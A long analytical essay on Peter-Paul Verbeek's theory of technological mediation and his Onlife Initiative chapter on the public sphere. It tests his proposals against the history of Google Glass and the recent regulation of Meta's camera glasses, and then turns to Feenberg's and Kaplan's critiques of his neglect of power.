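# Peter-Paul Verbeek on the politics of technological mediation and the Onlife Initiative

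## The Onlife Initiative and Verbeek's argument for shaping technology from within

Peter-Paul Verbeek is a Dutch philosopher of technology who built his reputation at the University of Twente. He holds that technologies help to shape how people perceive the world, act in it and tell right from wrong. He therefore argues that ethics should be part of designing and using technologies as they develop, rather than a judgment from outside about whether to accept them. His work belongs to postphenomenology, the school that the American philosopher Don Ihde founded to study how particular technologies shape human experience. Critics have long complained that the school neglects politics, including who owns a technology, who benefits from it and who makes decisions about it. In *Designing the public sphere*, a chapter written for a European Commission project called the Onlife Initiative, Verbeek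 (2014) applied his approach to public life.

### The Onlife Initiative

DG Connect, the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology, launched the project in February 2012. Nicole Dewandre of the Commission initiated it, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, chaired it. Floridi had earlier coined the word "onlife" for a life so connected that it no longer makes sense to ask whether a person is online or offline. Simon, a member, reports in *The ONLIFE Initiative* that thirteen scholars (the Manifesto's preface counts fifteen) met five times in Brussels between February and December, for two half-days each, and circulated papers of about a thousand words beforehand. The project was subtitled "a concept reengineering exercise". Its members asked whether the ideas behind rules on privacy or data protection still fitted the world, and left the rules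 themselves to others.

The group presented its Manifesto in Brussels on 8 February 2013, and the organisers invited responses from Nokia, Microsoft, AT&T and Google, as well as from people in consumer organisations and politics. The Onlife Initiative's *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015) starts from four transformations: the distinction between reality and virtuality blurs, the distinctions between human, machine and nature blur, information goes from scarce to abundant, and interactions take priority over free-standing things. Springer published the text in an open-access book with short commentaries and twelve longer chapters by members, including Verbeek's.

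One passage of the Manifesto closely resembles Verbeek's chapter. The group writes that a critical relation to technology should aim to understand from within how technologies shape people while people shape technologies, rather than aim at "a transcendental place outside these mediations". All the members endorsed that text, so they shared Verbeek's starting point, but not all of them drew his conclusions from it.

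### Technological mediation

Verbeek uses "technological mediation" to mean the way a technology in use helps to shape how people experience the world and act in it. His favourite example is obstetric ultrasound. In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) argues that a scan not only depicts the unborn child but also helps to shape what the child is for its parents and what they are in relation to the child. Once a scan can reveal a serious disease, expectant parents face a decision about abortion that earlier parents did not, even if they decide against it. The developers of ultrasound did not have medical diagnosis in mind, let alone a change in abortion practice.

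In 1990, Ihde sorted the relations between people and technologies into four kinds and gave each a schema. In these schemas, brackets group what belongs together in the user's experience, and an arrow shows where the user's attention goes.

| Relation | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human—technology) → world | Glasses, which the wearer looks through |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology—world) | A thermometer, whose number the user has to interpret |
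| Alterity | human → technology (world) | A copying machine, which the user deals with directly |
| Background | human (technology/world) | Air conditioning that switches itself on and off and sets the temperature and noise of a room |

The table is ordered by the technology's distance from the body, starting with technology that extends the senses and ending with technology that serves as a setting for experience. Verbeek thinks that newer information technology goes beyond both ends of this range, so he adds a relation at each.

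Verbeek places immersion beyond the background relation and gives it the schema human ↔ technology/world. The double arrow indicates that a smart environment senses the people in it and responds to them, whereas a background technology such as an air conditioner cools everyone in the room alike. His examples include doors in homes for the elderly that read a chip and open only for some residents, public cameras that detect suspicious behaviour, and mirrors in doctors' waiting rooms that recognise a patient and show how their face will look in ten years if they keep smoking. Each of these technologies involves a norm. Flagging suspicious behaviour requires some notion of what counts as suspicious, and people who walk past the camera have reason to adjust to that notion, whether or not anyone has stated it to them.

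Augmentation is at the other end, next to embodiment. A device such as Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and small transparent displays, lets the wearer look through it and also read information about what is in view. The wearer has two relations with the world at once, (human—technology) → world and human → (technology—world), so their attention is split.

It was fair to ask at the time how far such surroundings would ever exist. Ihde raised the question about Verbeek's earlier book *Moralizing Technology* (2011), in a symposium that Selinger introduced in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. Ihde suspected that Verbeek came a little too close to believing the promises made about smart environments. The ethical argument depends on the distinction between a setting that merely surrounds people and one that reacts to them, which holds even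 if Ihde was right.

### From "no outside" to accompaniment

If technologies help to shape perception and moral judgement, they also help to shape the people who judge technologies. For example, parents weigh up the result of a scan with an idea of parental responsibility that scanning has already altered. Verbeek concludes that nobody can criticise technology from a position that technology has not influenced.

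Verbeek thinks much of the ethics of technology treats humanity and technology as two opposing sides in a struggle. In this "opposition model", as he calls it, the ethicist is a border guard who lets some technologies through and turns others back. His main example in the chapter is the fear of a panopticon. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison in which guards in a central tower could observe every prisoner, while no prisoner could tell whether anyone was looking. Michel Foucault made the design famous by using it to analyze power, and some critics of information technology now warn of a panoptic society, without privacy and with power concentrated on one side. Verbeek grants that a critical attitude matters, but objects that these critics still set human subjects against technical objects, a division he thinks information technology has made obsolete. He compares being "against" technology to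 being against gravity or language, because all three form the basis of human existence.

The panopticon is an awkward example for this purpose because Bentham's prison uses a building to pit guards against prisoners, rather than pitting humanity against technology. Someone could accept everything Verbeek says about the intertwining of people and things and still object to the tower on the prisoners' behalf. The critics fear an unequal relation between groups of people, and blurring the line between subject and object does not change that relation.

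Verbeek must still explain how people can criticize technology if they cannot step outside it, and he draws his answer from Foucault's late essay *What is Enlightenment?* (1984). Foucault begins with Kant, who saw enlightenment as a way out of immaturity, the habit of accepting someone else's authority where one ought to use one's own reason. He then describes what he calls the blackmail of the Enlightenment, the demand that everyone declare themselves for it or against it. Foucault refuses to choose and treats enlightenment as an attitude instead of a doctrine. Where Kant asked which limits knowledge must not cross, Foucault asks how much of what seems universal and necessary is the product of particular, arbitrary constraints that people might go beyond. People can do this work at the limits of their own situation, without leaving it.

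Verbeek sees a similar blackmail in his own field, where anyone who blurs the line between humans and technology is suspected of having given up on ethics. He replies that people can stand at the limits of their technologically mediated lives and ask where each mediation comes from, what it does and whether it could be different. He calls the resulting practice technology accompaniment, a term from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. An ethicist who accompanies a technology helps shape its design, use and regulation while it develops.

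Verbeek assigns this work to several groups. Users should anticipate how a device will affect their lives and adapt their use of it, which he calls an ascetic practice. Designers should recognise that they shape social effects along with the product, so designing is a moral activity whether or not they want it to be. Policy-makers should "govern" technology, a word he prefers to "steer" because he thinks technological development has its own dynamic and human control over it is limited. They should mainly ask how to embed a technology well, and only secondarily whether to permit it.

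### Gravity, language and things with owners

The comparison with gravity and language is the weakest part of this argument. It is plausible for technology as a whole, since no human society has done without tools. But a chip-reading door, unlike gravity, has a manufacturer, a price and competitors, and its buyer is usually not the resident it keeps indoors. Language is a closer comparison, because it forms its speakers and they alter it as they use it, but no company sells it to one group of people for use on another. Two of Verbeek's own remarks would make no sense if applied to gravity. Early in the chapter, he observes that companies like Google and Philips are redesigning the world. Two years before, in *Politics of Things*, Verbeek (2012) had noted that the political role of material objects does not come out of democratic decision-making.

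The comparison with gravity is also odd given postphenomenology's method, which grew out of the empirical turn, when philosophers stopped theorising about "Technology" in general and began to study particular technologies. The comparison works only for technology in general and fails when applied to a particular door or camera.

Two critics in Selinger's symposium help show what goes wrong, although both were addressing a different claim, that moral agency belongs to people and things together. Martin Peterson objected that Verbeek's account fits the Matterhorn as well as it fits a thermometer, because the mountain also gives climbers experiences they could not otherwise have. On this objection, the account leaves out the fact that people make artefacts on purpose. Verbeek replied that a history of intentions cannot explain ultrasound, whose moral effects nobody intended, and that seeing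 those effects allows people to give the technology an "intentional future" by redesigning it. This is a good reply, but it also weakens his own comparison with gravity, which nobody can redesign.

Ibo van de Poel suggested a better analogy, with laws and social structures. These shape behaviour much as technologies do, and people both make them and judge them morally. A citizen shaped by the law since childhood can still coherently campaign to repeal a particular law. If technologies are like laws, the lack of a position outside technology rules out opposing technology as such, but people can still oppose a particular product.

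Verbeek does not deny this. He says in the chapter, and again in the 2013 essay, that mediations are not all equally desirable and that there can be grounds to reject a technology. This qualification reduces his case against the opposition model to a claim about tactics. He writes that the model "might not be the most productive" for people who want to change undesirable arrangements. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and he does not test it by comparing campaigns of resistance with projects of accompaniment. The chapter's abstract is less cautious and presents a choice between "critical engagement and powerless opposition", which looks rather like the kind of forced choice that Foucault called blackmail.

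Verbeek also uses only part of Foucault's essay. Much of it supports him, since Foucault distrusts programmes for a whole new society and prefers partial changes, such as those in relations between the sexes or in how people perceive insanity. But Foucault describes his critique as a possible transgression of limits, which is a more combative idea than accompaniment. He also observes that technologies, including techniques of communication, have increased what people can do and brought new forms of power, and he asks how to have the greater abilities without those forms of power. Verbeek's three questions about a mediation leave this out. Foucault also raises an objection that applies equally to Verbeek: people who confine themselves to local inquiries may let themselves be determined by larger structures that they do not see and cannot control. He answers that complete knowledge of one's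 limits is out of reach, and that local work can still be systematic if it keeps asking how people come to exercise power and submit to it, so an ethics that borrows the local method without that question lacks this answer.

### What makes a mediation good

In the chapter, Verbeek abandons the idea of controlling technology from outside by "pre-given criteria" and speaks of improving the quality of lives lived with technology. He does not say how to measure that quality, though anyone who reshapes a technology needs some idea of which changes would be better.

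Verbeek comes closest to a standard in the 2013 essay, where he adapts a scheme that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander devised for persuasive technologies. Designers should collect the arguments for and against the effects they intend and those they do not intend but could foresee. They should also examine the form of the influence, which may be strong or weak, open or hidden, and its outcomes for individuals and social practices. Verbeek applies this approach to a system that monitors people with a chronic lung disease through body sensors and advises them how much to exercise. A conventional review would check whether the system is safe, reliable and not too intrusive, whereas Verbeek asks how constant monitoring affects the way patients see themselves and who bears the blame when things go wrong. He suggests that designers might prevent patients from checking their condition more than twice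 a day, so that illness does not take over their lives, and that the rules of use might require regular visits to a nurse or doctor.

These are sensible proposals, and a yes-or-no review could easily have missed them. But the scheme is more useful for finding questions than for ranking answers. The door in the home for the elderly is meant to keep confused residents off the road, and a foreseeable side effect is that staff take them out less often. Its influence is strong and obvious, and the outcome is fewer accidents and less liberty. The designer should record all of this, but it doesn't settle how much confinement a gain in safety justifies, or whether the resident, the family or the management should decide.

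Verbeek's idea of freedom also helps somewhat. In his reply to his critics, he defines freedom as an explicit relation to the influences that act on a person, rather than the absence of those influences, as it is usually defined. Peterson called this Newspeak. Van de Poel, otherwise a critic, thought it showed convincingly that people can be moral agents in a world full of technology. If one accepts the definition, hidden influence is worse than open influence, because people cannot relate explicitly to something they cannot detect. That would count against concealed profiling or secret cameras. The definition is less helpful for judging influence that is visible to everyone but inescapable.

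Ihde thought Verbeek was wise to offer hints rather than a formula, and pointed towards virtue ethics, which centres on what kind of person one wants to be. That may be enough for someone deciding how to use her own phone, but it can hardly be enough for an official who has to set rules for a camera that will film thousands of people with different ideas of a good life.

Some of the sharpest criticism on this point has come from inside the approach. De Boer, Hoek and Kudina (2018), in *Can the technological mediation approach improve technology assessment?*, distinguish a weak and a strong reading of it. On the weak reading, studying mediations can improve the assessments that experts already make, but this involves no real commitment to the idea of mediation. On the strong reading, the approach changes the whole scope of people's engagement with new technologies, which makes it incompatible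 with existing forms of assessment. A similar dilemma applies to the standards used to evaluate mediations. If familiar values such as privacy stay fixed while technologies change, they work much like the pre-given criteria that Verbeek wanted to do without. If the values change along with the technologies, it is hard to say what would count as a change for the worse. Verbeek insists in the 2013 essay that evaluating mediations is part of accompaniment and not a relapse into the old kind of assessment, but this only classifies the activity and leaves open where designers should get their standards.

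### What the chapter means by the public sphere

The chapter does not define the public sphere, although the term is in its title, so readers have to infer the meaning from its examples. Cameras and sensors bring new norms for behaviour in public space. When online information about people is available in face-to-face encounters, the line between public and private shifts, as it did with newspapers, radio and television. The chapter links these changes to citizenship because people will need new codes of conduct, and an education to go with them, to live decently under these conditions. The abstract calls the skills involved "technologies of the self", a phrase borrowed from Foucault. The chapter treats the citizen mainly as a user who understands what devices do and handles them with care.

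In his chapter, Verbeek mentions policy-makers and wants regulation to look after the quality of a technology's place in society, but he does not discuss elections, parties or parliaments. He asks who determines which aspects of a person belong to the private realm, but does not answer. Other members of the group wrote more about institutions. Simon reports that, in the same set of papers, Sarah Oates proposed a digital Bill of Rights and Mireille Hildebrandt explored legal protection by design. In the Manifesto, the Onlife Initiative worried about profiling, targeted advertising and price discrimination, and noted that the internet extends public space even where private actors own and operate it. It called for a fairer balance of power and responsibility among public authorities, companies and citizens. The members said all this in the same document in which they gave up the search for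 a place outside technology, so Verbeek's philosophical premise did not require him to write so little about these matters.

One defence is that postphenomenologists never promised a political theory. Rosenberger, himself a postphenomenologist, says in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (2024) that the approach includes no account of democracy, rights or capitalism. He thinks it can still serve political work, often in combination with theories that do have such an account. Others have begun to combine the two, and *(Re)Designing the Public Sphere?* (2024) ends with a call for political theorists of technology to engage with the practices of designers and artists. This division of labour is reasonable, and it would excuse a chapter that only described how smart doors and cameras affect people. But in his chapter Verbeek also offers accompaniment as a way of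 governing, and governing requires somebody with a mandate and some procedure for people who disagree. Verbeek took up the question of power more directly in a 2013 article against the critical theorist Andrew Feenberg, and the question of how publics form in a 2020 essay.

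## Google Glass as the test case

Google Glass is the only example for which Verbeek works out what users, designers and policy-makers should each do, so it shows most clearly what accompaniment would involve in practice. His advice can also be compared with what happened. Google began selling the glasses to selected testers, called Explorers, in spring 2013 and stopped selling them to consumers less than two years later. Other companies have since turned camera glasses into a mass product.

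### A glance that might be a search

If two strangers met and one was wearing Glass, face recognition software could identify the other person, and the display could show the wearer whatever it found about them online. The other person would see only a pair of spectacles. They could not tell whether a search was running or what it had found, or correct it if the software mistook them for somebody else. Verbeek holds that this asymmetry makes open communication impossible and radically changes public space.

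"Impossible" is too strong, since interviewers read up on job candidates in advance and the two still manage to talk. But candidates expect this and usually supply the papers themselves, whereas Glass would extend the practice to anyone who walks past. Verbeek is more convincing about people whom nobody is looking up. Once everyone knows that a glance may be a search, a glance no longer means what it did, even if the wearer is only checking the time.

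That is very close to the fear of a panopticon, which Verbeek assigns to the opposition model. Noble and Roberts make the comparison explicitly in *Through Google-Colored Glass(es)*, where wearers become the watchers of people without Glass. They also describe who these people were, which Verbeek's example leaves out. Google offered Glass to wealthy and well-connected buyers at a time when tech workers' salaries were pushing poorer residents out of San Francisco. They think this explains much of the anger that wearers met there.

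### Manners, design and policy

Verbeek starts with users, whom he expects to develop codes of conduct, as they did when they learned not to answer their mobile phones in the middle of a conversation. The obvious code would be to take Glass off when talking to someone. This would help among friends and colleagues, but it would not help passers-by, and someone who wants to look up strangers in secret has no reason to follow it. The comparison with phones is also a little generous, because everyone notices when a person takes a call and can disapprove, but nobody can see a wearer reading email on the display. Verbeek accepts that manners will not be enough, and he makes three suggestions for designers.

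The first is a small warning light that comes on whenever face recognition is running. He says this would restore part of the symmetry. It would not restore all of it, because the bystander would learn that a search was happening but not what it found, and could refuse only by walking away.

He also suggests that the software should identify a face only after the wearer and the other person have looked each other in the eye for more than five seconds. By then, he reasons, they have gone well beyond the quick glances that are normal in public. This is his most inventive idea, because it protects passers-by without relying on the wearer's manners. However, a long look is not consent to a search, since a receptionist may have to look at a customer for that long to do her job.

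Finally, Google could let people help determine the profile that appears when a wearer looks them up, much as they write their own profiles on LinkedIn. This would give them more power than a light would. But Verbeek does not say whether a person could choose to have no profile, and someone who wanted to stay anonymous might have to register with Google to say so.

Verbeek's general advice to policy-makers is to give priority to embedding a technology well over deciding whether to permit it. He thinks a debate about whether to permit Glass would crowd out questions about the quality of its effects, while an unregulated launch would leave no room for criticism. He wants regulators to experiment, and to ask which information the device should disclose and whether people should have a right to adapt their profiles. He comes closest to proposing a law in a parenthetical remark that Google might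 "be obliged" to give people a say in those profiles.

### Ninety-six comments about privacy

Verbeek later returned to Glass with Olya Kudina to study how people were talking about it. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek 2019, first published online in August 2018) begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to influence early on, when nobody knows its effects, and hard to change once they are clear.

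Kudina and Verbeek add an ethical version of the dilemma, since in Verbeek's view technologies also change the values people use to judge them. Someone who asked in 2013 whether Glass violated privacy was using the idea of privacy current at the time, and people who grew up with such devices might mean something else by the word. Early in a technology's development, nobody knows how it will alter the standards for evaluating it, and by the time this becomes clearer, the technology is harder to redirect.

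Kudina and Verbeek find two existing responses inadequate. Some ethicists write scenarios of how morality and technology might change together, which they consider too speculative to be reliable. Others treat the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society and regulate it as they go, and so give up on anticipating its effects. Kudina and Verbeek propose to study how people work out what a value means when they first encounter a new device, a process the two call "morality in the making".

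They studied the comments on a satirical YouTube video about Glass, made by the media company Mashable and viewed 1,434,785 times. They narrowed the 2,064 comments down to 96, coded these into themes and analysed four conceptions of privacy in detail. They state that the results are exploratory and not representative.

Ninety-six comments are enough to show that a way of thinking exists. If people commenting on a single video mean several different things by "privacy", a designer who promises to protect privacy has to decide which of them to protect. The comments cannot show how common each conception is, because the sample includes fewer than one comment in twenty and most viewers wrote nothing. That would take a survey like the one described in CNIL's *Smart glasses*. In January 2026 the French data protection authority questioned 2,128 people representing the adult population of France,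 and 67% thought that smart glasses put privacy at risk, though this figure does not show what they meant by privacy.

The study is weaker evidence that Glass changed anyone's values. In her later book *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023), Kudina lists several ways in which technologies can affect a value. They may help to reaffirm an existing meaning, shift the emphasis, challenge the dominant definition or make a new meaning possible. Without a record of what the commenters thought beforehand, it is hard to tell from their comments on one video whether Glass revealed an old meaning or helped to create a new one. Most of them had probably never worn Glass and were responding to a joke about it, so the video may have shaped their views as much as the device did.

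Kudina also writes in the book that research on how people make moral sense of technology should attend to particular people, their concerns and their cultural setting. Interviews suit this better than online comments. Between March and August 2026, the sociologist Yann Bruna interviewed seven users of smart glasses and fifteen non-users chosen for their varied backgrounds. His sample is even smaller and no more representative, but he could ask people what they meant. In *The connected gaze*, Bruna (2026) found that the glasses revived panoptic fears and exposed a power relation between observer and observed, though the same people increasingly occupy both positions.

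### What happened to Glass

Google tried versions of two of Verbeek's remedies. The display lit up when Glass was active, and wearers normally had to speak or touch the frame to start recording. Google presented both as signals to people nearby. In February 2014 it also published etiquette advice, telling Explorers to ask permission before filming others and not to be "creepy or rude".

Neither measure ended the objections to Glass. Privacy commissioners from several countries had written to Google's chief executive in June 2013, complaining that the company had not discussed the issues in detail with most of them. Some bars and restaurants declared themselves "Glass-free", and Las Vegas casinos banned wearers for fear of cheating. Noble and Roberts mention physical attacks on wearers and cite an April 2014 poll in which 72% of the public objected to Glass on privacy grounds.

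Google announced in mid-2013 that it would not allow face recognition apps on Glass, which left Verbeek's light, five-second rule and profiles with nothing to regulate. Noble and Roberts considered the ban mostly irrelevant because wearers could install software from other sources.

In January 2015 Google stopped selling Glass to consumers. Public opposition may have contributed, but Glass also cost 1,500 dollars, had a short battery life and lacked an obvious purpose. Astro Teller, who ran the Google division responsible, said afterwards that the company had wrongly signalled that Glass was a finished product. Nobody has shown how much each of these factors mattered. Google went on selling a version to businesses until 2023, for jobs in which workers need to see instructions while keeping both hands free. This looks like the good embedding Verbeek wanted, though Google reached it after the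 wider public had rejected the device.

### Camera glasses on sale again

Meta now dominates the smart-glasses market with glasses made with EssilorLuxottica, the parent company of Ray-Ban. They sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, about 80% of the world market, according to *因隐私问题，荷兰多个组织要求法院叫停Meta智能眼镜销售* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The most common consumer models have a camera and a voice assistant but no display, so they do not offer augmentation in Verbeek's sense. Public concern has therefore moved from wearers secretly searching for information to wearers secretly filming people.

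These glasses are also harder to spot than Glass was. The G7 data protection authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026) says manufacturers aim for designs that are "intentionally indistinguishable from ordinary glasses". Bystanders therefore depend on a small white light on the frame that comes on when the camera records. It resembles Verbeek's warning light but signals filming instead of face recognition. There is now a fair amount of evidence about how well it works.

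Much of that evidence is unfavourable. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports findings by the German organisation HateAid that 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta and judged that its light had limited visibility. It concluded that people may lawfully use the glasses only in exceptional cases (Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*).

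The Dutch authority tested six models in September and October 2026, and anoni.net summarised the results in *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). Only one had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions. All but one went on recording when testers covered the light, although the manufacturers say this should not be possible. The authority did not name the brands, so these results may not apply to Meta, whose newer firmware fixes the problem according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. But some of Meta's AI functions use the camera while the light stays off, according to Meta's own documents, which Knake (2026) cites in *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED*.

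Verbeek's original scenario has also come close to reality. In June 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that Meta had put dormant face recognition code, called NameTag, into the app that accompanies its glasses. The system could match a face against profiles stored on the wearer's phone without notifying the person it identified, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta called the feature "purely exploratory". It removed the code within days of the report and the protests that followed, according to *VICTORY* (2026), which Quintin and Alajaji wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned against it.

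### The rules in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a wearer's legal duties depend largely on what they do with a recording. The European Data Protection Board, the EU body that coordinates national regulators, explains in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) that sharing a video only with a friend or relative falls under an exemption for purely personal activity, but posting it publicly gives the wearer legal duties towards everyone in the picture.

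Manufacturers and AI providers have their own duties whenever they decide why and how to process the images, and the board says they should not rely on wearers to fulfil them. The board also wants more than a small light, and its chair, Anu Talus, suggested bright lights, sounds, notifications on bystanders' phones and distinctive designs. The statement is preliminary and binds no particular company.

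National authorities have mostly tried to control where and how people use the glasses. *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator advises consumers not to buy general-purpose models for now and urges cafés and festivals to exclude them through house rules, but does not consider an outright ban the solution. The Dutch cabinet sees no reason for a general ban either. Hamburg's parliament has called for a ban on public transport and in swimming pools, and courts in England, Wales and New York State have also imposed restrictions.

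Most of this fits Verbeek's advice to policy-makers. A rule that keeps cameras out of changing rooms but allows them on mountain paths regulates how a device enters social life. It also leaves the technology available to people who benefit from it, such as blind users whose glasses can describe what is in front of them.

### Did refusal do the work of redesign?

Refusing to offer face recognition has so far protected bystanders better than Verbeek's redesign would have. Google ruled it out in 2013, and Meta withdrew its code in 2026 under public pressure, so neither company ended up offering the function. Under Verbeek's five-second rule, a wearer could have identified a stranger after a long look. But this protection is fragile, because a company can restore the function in a software update. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that the Hamburg authority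 found empty database tables for face data when it examined Meta's app.

Refusal did less to stop filming. The rejection of Glass may have delayed camera glasses for some years, but the next generation had the same problem and a less conspicuous frame. This supports Verbeek's view that rejecting a product does little to improve what comes after it. His theory can also be used against Meta's defence, in a case now before an Amsterdam court, that it did not design its glasses for secret filming and is not responsible for misuse. If Verbeek is right that designers help to shape the social effects of their products, Meta's intentions do not settle whether it is responsible, because a camera in an ordinary-looking frame makes secret filming easier whether or not anyone meant it to.

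The same disputes count against his advice to put embedding first and permission second. In Germany, the visibility of the light helps determine whether shops may sell the glasses. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the relevant rules, considered a ban impossible because the light makes recording recognisable, but Hamburg's authority disagreed. The possibility of a ban therefore gives Meta a strong commercial reason to make the light visible.

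The claimants in Amsterdam, among them the Dutch consumers' association, use the same tactic. They want the court to suspend sales until Meta prevents people from filming others without their knowledge, with penalties of €100,000 a day for each defendant, up to €100 million. Meta's lawyer replied that this would amount to a forced recall and would do nothing about similar products. The court expects to rule by 24 December 2026. The claimants are asking for a ban in order to get a redesign, a combination that Verbeek's contrast between opposition and engagement makes hard to see.

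### Where the recordings go

A major fear in the comments Kudina and Verbeek studied was that Google would share data with governments. This fear was reasonable at the time because Edward Snowden had begun in June 2013 to reveal how American intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. Noble and Roberts also link distrust of Glass to those revelations.

Most of the remedies in Verbeek's chapter concern the relationship between the wearer and the person in front of them. Taking Glass off during a conversation is a courtesy to that person, the warning light informs them, and the five-second rule keeps strangers from identifying them at a glance. None of these remedies limits what Google may store or hand over to a government. Editable profiles come closer, since they would give people some control over the information Google displays, but the company would still hold it. The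 chapter is therefore a strong example for critics who say that Verbeek's approach ignores ownership and production.

The gap matters more now that the glasses send images to AI services. The Dutch authority found that every AI function it tested processed data on external servers, mostly outside the EU, and that users could not find out which companies received the data. One pair sent traffic to a server in China, although its privacy statement listed Singapore. The G7 authorities note reports that human reviewers have seen nudity and sexual acts in footage from smart glasses, probably without the wearer realising that anyone would see it.

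Bystanders may soon have less say over whether companies train AI on images of them. The EDPB thinks companies will find it very hard to justify such training, but EU governments support GDPR changes that would make it easier to justify and would drop a proposed unconditional right to object, as Soares reports. Meta denied in the Amsterdam court that it unlawfully uses footage from the glasses for training. People who suspect otherwise would struggle to check, because even a perfectly visible light would show only that the camera was on.

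## Feenberg and Kaplan on power, and Verbeek's reply

Critics complained before Google Glass appeared that Verbeek paid too little attention to companies. In 2009 the journal *Human Studies* published a symposium on his first book, *What Things Do* (2005), with three reviews and a reply from Verbeek. Two of the reviewers, the philosophers Andrew Feenberg and David Kaplan, admired much of the book but thought it neglected power.

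### The 2009 symposium

Verbeek's model case in the book, as Selinger retells it, is a couch. The Dutch design firm Eternally Yours had noticed that people throw most products away long before they wear out, and it looked for ways to make owners more attached to their things. Sigrid Smits designed a velour for it with a stitched pattern that becomes visible only as the couch wears. The couch therefore grows more interesting with age, which gives its owner a reason to keep it. Verbeek uses the French sociologist Bruno Latour's word "script" for behaviour that designers build into an object in this way.

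In his review of Verbeek's *What things do*, Feenberg (2009) called the book's synthesis of Heidegger, Ihde and Latour "a starting point rather than a destination". He objected that postphenomenologists disregard the political implications of technology and have not come to terms with its power.

Kaplan (2009) made more specific criticisms in *What things still don't do*. He praised Verbeek's account of how things help to shape experience, but said it lacked an analysis of the material conditions of production and a criticism of the social and political setting in which people design and use things. He also thought that Verbeek undervalued what liberal moral and political theory can contribute to judging technology. He argued that things mediate between whole societies and the world, as well as between a single user and the world, and that Verbeek did not explain how any particular mediation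 had come about. Kaplan recommended "a detour through the rough ground of political economy".

On this view, Verbeek's account of the couch may be correct, but it begins only once the couch is in use. By the time the pattern appears, somebody has been paid to weave the velour and a firm has decided that a long-lived couch will sell. Other manufacturers may earn more when customers replace their furniture sooner. Those facts explain why such couches are rare better than the experience of sitting on one does. A liberal, who cares about individual rights and consent, might add that the firm is influencing its customers' feelings without having asked them. The lack of consent is trivial for a couch but serious for a door that keeps elderly people indoors.

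In *Let's make things better*, Verbeek (2009) discussed the book's social and political relevance and then its relation to liberalism. On liberalism, he focused on his own proposal that designers should deliberately shape the material environment with mediation in mind. He was right to focus on this, because the proposal gives designers influence over people who never agreed to it. He gave a fuller answer on power two years later, when he was also arguing against a rival theory.

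### How a design can favour one group

Feenberg calls that theory the critical theory of technology. He took its central problem from the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist thinkers that included Herbert Marcuse. They observed that technical progress often brought more domination instead of more freedom, but never clearly explained how a machine that works well could also be unjust.

Feenberg (2013), in *The Mediation is the Message*, answers by distinguishing two kinds of bias. Substantive bias rests on prejudice and false beliefs, so facts and arguments can expose it. Formal bias involves no prejudice. For example, many everyday tools suit right-handed people, though their makers had nothing against left-handed people. A factory may run efficiently and still leave its workers with repetitive tasks and no say in how the work is organised. Feenberg models this idea on Marx's account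 of the market, where people exchange things of equal value but the outcome is unequal.

Formal bias gets into technology through what Feenberg calls the design code, which translates social demands into technical specifications. Before kerbs had ramps, society treated disability as a private problem, and people in wheelchairs met an obstacle at every crossing. Once society accepted some responsibility for their freedom of movement, engineers designed ramps into the kerbs. People soon forget that anyone had to fight for such a change, and the new design comes to seem like the only sensible one.

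Feenberg's main example of users changing a design is the Internet. The Pentagon developed its predecessor, Arpanet, so that people could share time on large computers. Each machine on the network managed its own data, so no central operator could prevent experiments, and users turned the network into a medium for conversation and community. Feenberg calls this "democratic rationalization", because ordinary people improved a technical system and widened the range of interests it served. Such changes come from lawsuits, hearings, public controversies, participation in design and inventive use, and seldom from elections. In the early essay *Subversive Rationalization* he had already warned that democracy would wither if it did not extend beyond the state to the parts of life that technology organises.

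In 2013 Feenberg credited network neutrality, the policy of giving no type of data priority over another, with keeping business from turning the Internet into another broadcast medium. In *Critical Constructivism*, a later restatement of his theory, he writes that a few large corporations have since taken control of the Internet and built the major platforms to harvest personal data. This fits the theory, since the design changed when control did, but it makes the users' achievement look much less secure. Gertz (2020), in *Democratic Potentialities and Toxic Actualities*, finds a blind spot in Feenberg's work on the Internet. He thinks Feenberg can show what technologies might become politically, but needs postphenomenology to understand what they are now.

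Feenberg explains the general pattern through "operational autonomy", the freedom of managers to make technical choices without consulting the people affected. Managers tend to choose machines that preserve this freedom, such as those that break skilled work into simple steps, making workers cheaper and easier to control. They need not be greedy or malicious to do so, because a firm that ignores competition fails.

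The Soviet Union is an obvious problem for this explanation, because it ended private ownership of industry and still ran its factories in much the same way. Feenberg replies that the Soviets adopted technologies and management methods from the capitalist West, and that the old division of labour came with the machines. This is plausible, but if a machine's design can bring a hierarchy into a country that has ended private ownership, then changing the owners is not enough. Somebody also has to study what the machines themselves do to people, and Verbeek does that better than most Marxists.

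### Power that forms people

In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), Verbeek based his answer on Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*. Foucault describes how the power that a king possessed gave way in modern Europe to a power that prisons, schools, hospitals and factories exercise by training people. These institutions also produce the norms by which people count as healthy or ill, normal or abnormal. The people they train apply those norms to themselves, so power helps make them who they are.

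Verbeek takes this to support his own view of technology. If power helps form people, they cannot treat it simply as an outside force pressing on a self that already existed. On this reading, which he calls hermeneutic, people owe their identity to the structures of power around them, much as things owe their meaning to their context. He concludes that opposing these structures would be "nonsensical", because people can try to escape them only in terms the structures supplied.

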